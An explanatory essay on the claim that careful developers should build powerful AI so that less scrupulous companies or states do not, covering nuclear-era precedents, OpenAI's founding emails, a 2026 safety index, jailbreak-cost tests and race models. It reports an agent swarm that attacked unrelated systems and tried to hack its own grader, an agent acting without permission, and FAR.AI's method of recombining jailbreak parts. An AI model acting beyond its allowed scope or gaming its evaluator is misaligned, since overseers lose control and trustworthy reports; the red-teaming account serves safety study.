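# The risk that the least scrupulous actors end up controlling powerful AI, and what is at stake for humanity

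## What is the argument about leaving AI to the unscrupulous?

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months earlier, said that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

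Many AI developers and some governments reason that a dangerous technology is coming, and that if people with scruples decline to build it, people with fewer scruples will build it instead, which would be worse. They conclude that the people with scruples should go ahead. A scrupulous developer, in this sense, gives up speed, money or power to reduce harm to others. A less scrupulous actor, which may be a company, a state, a group or one person, gives up less, through recklessness, ruthlessness or malice. Whether Anthropic or any of its rivals counts as scrupulous is an open question, and every company has an interest in the answer.

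The argument concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers able to build them. Few organisations can afford the computing power to train such a system, so a frontier developer is typically a company like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The stakes come from the "powerful AI" these companies are trying to build, which *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

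### The five premises

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one developer does.
2. If a careful developer stops, a less careful one takes its place.
3. The outcome depends heavily on who is in control.
4. A careful developer can stay careful while it competes.
5. No better course, such as joint restraint, is available.

The conclusion is that careful developers should build powerful AI.

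Even if powerful AI is coming anyway, a worse developer would not necessarily fill the gap left by a company that quit the frontier. Powerful AI could arrive on schedule without Anthropic, with the remaining companies much the same as before. Anthropic claims less on this point than the argument needs. According to Fudan University's summary of a report Anthropic issued in 2026, a single laboratory that halts while competitors advance falls behind technically and commercially and does not achieve its broader safety aims. But a company's falling behind harms the world only if its absence makes the remaining developers, or the systems they build, more dangerous.

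Amodei argues that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. A developer's safeguards affect whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and careful training affects whether the developer can control the model. This argument assumes that enough care makes the technology safe. If it does not, a careful developer is little better than a careless one. Amodei acknowledges this in a parenthetical remark about the belief that safe AI is possible: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

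Careful developers may not stay careful under competition. Amodei calls the commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real". In such a race, rivals cut back on safety because each fears that the others will. Amodei hopes that a "race to the top", Anthropic's name for rivals copying one another's safety practices, will counteract this pressure.

Anthropic's position on joint restraint changed during 2026. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a critical commentary from the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, quotes the company as writing that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". Anthropic added that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments will have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. By September, Amodei was proposing a three-step plan for pacing frontier AI development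 that ends in coordination with authoritarian governments. The argument about leaving AI to the unscrupulous assumes that such coordination is absent, and one of its best-known proponents is now trying to create a partial version of it.

### Three kinds of harm

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Amodei sees a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a small forerunner. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar inclinations could take over the entire internet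 through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI competes with Amodei's company, Anthropic, so there is reason to read his account with some caution, though he also admits to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to harm others, and the examples people raise most often are cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2022, researchers showed that a model meant for generating medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons. This example comes from *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology.

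Concentration of power means a few people using AI to gain power that nobody else can check. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and dictatorship, distinguishes the head of a company that controls the most advanced AI from a government that uses AI to watch and predict its population until political opposition becomes impossible. It also considers an AI that pursues its own goals and that humans cannot stop, which is a case of loss of control. Amodei extends the worry to democracies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he draws absolute red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and his main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button".

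A company's caution protects against some of these harms better than others. Testing and safeguards can make misuse and loss of control less likely. But a careful company that wins the race outright would hold power that nobody else can check, and good engineering habits don't guarantee that its leaders would use that power well.

### From the German bomb to the pause letter

The reasoning is decades older than the AI industry. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two émigré physicists in Britain, described how separating the isotopes of uranium would make a "super-bomb" possible. They thought it "quite possible that nobody in Germany has yet realized" this, and urged secrecy so that no rumour would set a German scientist thinking. They also considered what to do on the assumption that Germany had the weapon or would get it. They argued that no shelter would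 protect people on a large scale and that the most effective reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Production should therefore start as soon as possible, they wrote, even if there was no intention to use the bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, found the idea of an atomic bomb abhorrent. By November 1939, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, his fear of a German bomb had outweighed his reluctance, and he asked for permission to begin research. He explained why in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996): "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used." The fear proved groundless, though nobody on the British side knew that at the time. For deterrence, Britain and America needed only to match Germany. People who make the argument about AI usually want more than parity. They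 want the careful developer to be at the frontier and, in Amodei's national version, they want to keep authoritarian states from getting there first.

In the AI industry, the argument appears in the emails that led to OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk about whether anything could stop people from building AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," Altman wrote, and if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects this exchange and many others made public through the court case between the two men. That November, in an email OpenAI has since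 published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

Google was the feared company because its parent owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* reports that Musk wrote that year that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. In a later interview, Musk said OpenAI exists because he believed Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. One reader of the collected emails doubts that Page mattered much, and suspects that Musk would have found some plausible fault with any competitor. That suspicion is hard to prove, but it points to a weakness in the argument, which is that whoever makes it also decides who counts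 as the worse actor.

OpenAI's founders soon applied the same reasoning to one another. Musk feared that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could become a dictator through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and wrote that it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

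Anthropic, whose founding team included people who had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, explained why it exists in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It argued mainly that a safety laboratory needs frontier models of its own to do its research. The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to gather compelling evidence of it. The company acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because safety-minded research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, while excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. It also considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control an AI broadly more capable than people, and wrote that in that case "we must not develop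 or deploy very advanced AI systems".

That case for working at the frontier would stand even if every rival were equally careful. Askell and Carlsmith make the comparison with worse developers explicit in a later document, *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude's character and values. They describe the company's existence as "a calculated bet" and write that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

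Two weeks after Anthropic's 2023 statement, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the most prominent public call to stop. It asked all AI laboratories to cease training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. Several famous replies made the argument about leaving AI to the unscrupulous. Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says* quotes the investor Bill Ackman, who wrote that a pause would give "the bad guys six more months to catch up", and that delaying the Manhattan Project to let the Nazis catch up would have been a mistake. Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reports that Schmidt opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon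 Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*, reports that Gates, whose old company Microsoft was then racing Google for the AI market, said that anyone who paused only "the good guys" was probably hurting themselves. The same article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google, had not signed "because if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and because it is very hard to verify whether anyone is doing the work.

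The signatories had asked for a public and verifiable pause that would "include all key actors", with a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Gates's remark about pausing only the good guys therefore does not apply to the proposal, but Hinton's doubt about verification concerns a central part of it. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. It also believed that the laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue.

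Some opponents of the letter made arguments that did not depend on unscrupulous rivals. Andrew Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* describes how he and Yann LeCun, both prominent AI researchers, argued that the supposed harms were sensationalistic and that a pause was unworkable without government intervention, which would do even more damage to competition and innovation. Looking back in 2026, Amodei argues instead that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, so the extra time would have been of little use.

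### A worse company or a worse state

The danger in the corporate form of the argument is a more reckless company, as in Altman's email about Google or the "calculated bet" of Claude's constitution. In the national form it is an authoritarian state, as in Schmidt's remark about China and Amodei's essays of 2026. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) surveys a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, and it includes both forms. The corporate one is that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so weak enforcement would hurt them for no gain. The national one is that China would catch up if America paused and China did not. Nora Belrose, a participant in the debate, added that a pause in some countries would drive the least safety-conscious researchers to the others.

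The fear of less scrupulous companies and the fear of less scrupulous foreign states call for different remedies. A law that binds every company in a country largely addresses the first, because a careful company doesn't lose ground to domestic rivals that must follow the same rules. The law does nothing about a foreign state, and if it slows domestic industry, it may make that fear more pressing. "Less scrupulous" also has a different meaning in each case. A reckless company skimps on testing, while an authoritarian government might test its systems thoroughly and then use them to repress its own people. Evidence about the safety practices of Chinese laboratories would therefore settle only part of the question about China.

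Neither form of the argument requires the careful side to go as fast as it can. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and uses its lead for safety work. If China is two years behind, the West can stop for slightly less than two years and still be ahead. A single leading laboratory could in theory do this by itself. But it may be that nobody knows how large the lead is, or when AI is about to become dangerous.

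Critics dispute almost every part of the argument. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes the national version, arguing that authoritarian rule at home does not make a state a threat to other countries. Internet Governance Project challenges the idea that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that challenge is right, it matters less who gets there first. In the debate that Alexander surveys, Quintin Pope regards centralised power as the biggest threat from AI and opposes rules that would concentrate it in a few supposedly safer companies. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak says the statement does not discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate that the company's founders, funders and employees would face. The Decoder reports that some of those who accuse Anthropic of stoking fear see an attempt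 to limit competition. A commenter on the OpenAI emails thinks the founders made things much worse by joining the race in order to steer it.

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate* challenges the claim that a company would be foolish to stop alone while worse actors carried on. If a frontier company gave up its position and revenue over a danger it had found, governments and rivals might believe the warning in a way they would not believe a press release. The rivals' next move would then be harder to predict than the argument implies.

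## Which actors are less scrupulous, and how can anyone tell?

People call an AI developer unscrupulous for at least three failings. Recklessness means accepting risks to other people, ruthlessness means using power against them, and malice means wanting them harmed. A developer can have one of these failings without the others, so one that has been proven reckless may not be malicious.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a record that looks reckless. It received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts assessed nine companies. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also criticised the company over reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors on a large scale. Malice isn't needed to explain this, since a company in a hurry that gave little thought to the consequences could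 end up with the same record.

A developer can be ruthless without being reckless, and censorship is an example. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, reported censorship in models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. A model that reliably withholds what a government wants withheld is working as intended, and more careful engineering would only make it censor more reliably.

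Malicious people can use AI to do harm without developing it themselves. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices. They needed only a model whose safeguards they could get past, or one they could download and alter.

Law can also make an actor behave well without giving it any scruples, but the good behavior will last only as long as the law requires it. The Index's reviewers gave the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for safety, but attributed most of it to Chinese regulation and described their reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". In the West, five companies published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and several American states.

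Public scrutiny has a similar effect, mostly on conduct the public can see. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index, but reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

### Grading companies and their policies

For the July 2026 edition of the Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether a company protects whistleblowers. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in six domains, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The table gives the overall score and the grades in three domains.

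| Company | Home country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
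| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leading American companies scored well above every Chinese one. Among the rest, nationality is a poor guide to a company's score. xAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies, and Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI law. On current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI. No company did well on existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

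Neither the three Chinese companies nor Mistral has published a safety framework. But the reviewers judged Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. They also praised Alibaba Cloud for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave, and thought it had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

The institute that runs the Index also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has a position in this debate. But it left the grading to the panel, and one panellist, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

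A more serious weakness is that the reviewers relied mainly on what companies choose to publish. A company that works carefully but says little about it will get a low grade. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. The Index also omits Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which produced some of China's strongest models in the second half of 2026.

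Comparisons of written policies are even narrower. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, records which elements each company's policy contains. Nine policies, including xAI's, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. But the Index's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

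A policy can also make a company look worse than it is. In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI rated published frameworks on 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), the scale runs from 0% for a principle the framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary measures. Anthropic came top with 35% and xAI scored 18%. Google DeepMind got only 20% because its policies contained few firm commitments, even though SaferAI's founder thought some of its safety research was good.

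### Testing the models themselves

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the Index does not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. That takes a test of the model.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked the safeguards of four leading Western models under identical conditions. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards) into parts, built a toolkit that recombined the parts automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking, and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one.

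FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. For xAI's Grok 4.5, developing an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, although Google DeepMind came third in the Index. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against these attacks. The result is fairly good evidence of recklessness, since Google and xAI could have fixed the weaknesses without a scientific breakthrough. The dollar figures apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker could probably find more weaknesses.

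FAR.AI tested no Chinese models. Some evidence about them comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The two institutes published their results a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026.

One of their tests used 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In another test, models attacked a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had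 no active defenders.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the study doesn't compare the two countries' safeguards, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. CAISI did compare security in an earlier evaluation and found DeepSeek's models behind American ones. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government has a stake in the result. Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 study makes it somewhat easier to trust.

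### How far behind the leaders are they?

Carelessness matters more in a developer close to the frontier. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a new model, was about eight months behind the frontier. The British institute found a smaller gap in hacking ability, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the figures are the institute's and don't favor the American companies.

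Kimi K3 briefly made the gap look smaller still. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see, in tests by the evaluator Arena. The hacking tests a week later gave very different results. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the choice of measure probably matters more here than any bias, because two models can have similar scores on routine questions and be far apart on long, difficult tasks.

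By December the gap had widened, at least on one broad measure. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported on 8 December that no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that models do as agents. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

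Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the Chinese lag may be as long as nine months because of export controls, China's immature chips and an American crackdown on copying models. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the best Chinese laboratories in late 2026, though the lag on any particular skill could be shorter or longer.

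Meta and xAI also trail the leading American companies by some distance. In Huxiu's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all of the top ten models, and the tenth scored 51 points, so neither Meta nor xAI had a model within 14 points of the leader. On this measure, the company with the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's test was not among those closest to building the most powerful systems. That could change quickly if it acquired enough money and computing power.

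Governments don't need to train a frontier model to use one. The American government can buy access to the best systems or restrict them by order. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department had Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its June release, citing national security. The institute also says the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic refused and lost the contract. xAI has committed to supplying military AI "without ideological constraints". American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese army, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. If the Chinese government relies on such companies, its models are probably months behind American ones.

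A careful developer's customers can still use its technology with terrible results, because safeguards against terrorists don't limit what an army does with a model. Reviewers for the Index criticised Anthropic, the top-ranked company, for "questionable military engagements". *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

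By the British measurements, the best open-weight model was several months behind the leading models in hacking ability, and so were the people who download such models. Most of them don't want to hurt anybody. But users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it once people have copied it. In The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Publishing such a model may be reckless even when the publisher means well, because a few malicious users will have it too.

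### Copying and stealing models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which can cheaply pass on some of the first model's abilities. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, accused virtually all of China's leading laboratories of doing this to American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. He also said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that facilitated distillation. His estimate of the current lead fits the independent figures reasonably well, but his estimate of the lead without distillation is much harder to check, and Anthropic was calling for tighter controls on China at the time.

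The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder takes Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the charge. This is thin evidence, because a laboratory short of computing power might produce the same pattern without copying anyone. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatening sanctions over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks". China's Fudan University sees the campaign as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

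American companies are in an awkward position here because they trained their own models on unlicensed data. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Willison relays analyst Ben Thompson's proposal that the law protect such training and, in return, bar American companies from forbidding distillation. Thompson thinks distillation is nearly impossible to prevent anyway, since it consists of asking a model questions.

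Covert distillation shows that a laboratory will break a rival's rules to catch up, but not that it would risk lives. The practice may still make the world more dangerous, because some of the safeguards on a leading model are separate filters and monitors, which distillation does not copy.

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would be worse. A thief with enough computing power to run them would have the original model without the safeguards around it, and would match the leading developers until the next release. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their weights, so the Future of Life Institute could not grade them on it. METR found that 11 companies' policies cover weight security, but outsiders can't easily verify what the policies promise.

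An espionage case from October 2026 shows that the threat to AI companies' secrets can come from inside. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that a court has since released him and quotes his lawyer as looking forward to defending the case. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations, not model weights. The alleged link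 is to Saudi Arabia, which seldom features in a debate mostly about China.

### Everyone claims to be the careful one

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be very dangerous for America and other countries. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing called the essay "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. President Trump rejected a slowdown because America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. After such remarks, a Chinese official might understandably take American talk of safety to be about staying ahead.

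Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He criticizes a plan, defended by Scott Alexander, in which the AI companies most concerned with safety build up as large a lead as they can and then use it to make one powerful system safe. Buterin says the plan differs in tone from openly nationalist calls to win the race, but that both come down to the claim that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate.

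Buterin argues against Alexander by citing Alexander's own earlier praise of logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing ahead because you trust yourself lacks this asymmetry, since a bad actor can do it just as well and with just as much conviction. Buterin adds that in many conflicts both sides sincerely believe they are just, and both may have good reasons.

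Buterin sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that whole countries will depend on a few firms if those firms control the best AI, and that wider access can help people defend themselves. He also expects several self-described safety laboratories following the same plan to start treating one another as threats.

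The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supports part of his case. An American company's lapse caused the damage. Hugging Face investigated the attack with the help of a Chinese company's model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute*.

Still, some differences between developers don't depend on how they see themselves. An attacker needed $58 to defeat Grok's safeguards and would have needed at least $14,000 to defeat Claude's. Whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release is also a matter of fact. Buterin's objection is therefore weaker against the claim that Anthropic takes more care than xAI, which anyone can check by repeating the tests. It is much stronger against the claim that the world would be safer if America led in AI than if China did. That depends on how each government would use the most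 capable AI, and none of these tests or scorecards covers governments.

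## Does competition favour developers who cut corners?

Safety grades and attack tests describe how carefully developers behave now. A close race could make them less careful, and a developer that stayed careful might lose. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races. The models show what conditions a race to the bottom needs, though they cannot predict what Anthropic or the Chinese government will do.

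### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level then determines the risk to everybody. If it is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the winner's AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

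Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity, where enmity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds losing. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.2. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. The leader responds by lowering its safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk for the trailing team. Armstrong and colleagues show that this happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity.

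| Enmity | Safety of a leader who is 0.2 ahead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader has a safety of 0.4, and the laggard would have to drop to 0.2 to catch up. That would give it a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it accepts defeat, it has a 40% chance of seeing its rival succeed, which is worth 0.5 to it. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking.

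The argument that AI shouldn't be left to the unscrupulous rests on a belief very close to enmity. Someone who thinks a victory for China, or for Google, would be as bad as a catastrophe has an enmity of 1. When both sides think this way, the leader cuts corners to stay ahead, and disaster becomes more likely even if one side is right about the other.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The next table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. In this case, a team's natural advantage can be up to twice as large as the most it could gain by abandoning safety.

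| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

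Knowing how close their rivals are can also encourage teams to cut corners. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Once two teams discover that they are almost level, each can see that cutting corners slightly would put it in front.

### A team that refuses to go below a minimum

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team has the same values, so none is more scrupulous than another. But the model's payoffs are still enough to work out what would happen to a team that refused to let its safety fall below a fixed minimum.

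Suppose the leader never lets its safety level fall below 0.9, so it never accepts more than a 10% chance of disaster. Its rival can overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.9 minus the lead. This stops being worthwhile for the rival once the lead is at least the leader's minimum safety level multiplied by the enmity. The leader therefore needs a lead of 0.9 to win when enmity is 1, 0.45 when it is 0.5, and only 0.18 when it is 0.2.

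With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the careful team loses, so competition favours the team that cuts corners. But the rival only has to cut safety enough to overtake it, so the rival wins with a safety of just under 0.7 and about a 30% chance of disaster. If the careful team had given up its safety minimum to stay in front, it would have won with a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Anyone who wanted only to avoid a disaster should therefore prefer that the careful team keep its minimum and lose.

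The careful team may disagree. At an enmity of 1 it gets nothing from its rival's success, so a 20% chance of its own success looks better than losing. Whether it should abandon its minimum depends on whether the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If the team abandons its minimum and is wrong about that, it raises the risk of disaster from 30% to 80% for no good reason.

A firm minimum level of safety helps even when the careful team is behind. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, and knows that its only rival will never let safety fall below 0.9, can take every precaution and still win. This works only if the leader believes the promise, and it doesn't show whether real companies would keep such promises under pressure.

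### Races between states

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. In their model, a higher score makes a state more likely to win but does not guarantee it. How much a small lead improves a state's chances depends on what they call the decisiveness of the race.

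Races are usually more dangerous when their outcome depends less on luck. If luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of early nuclear research, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission.

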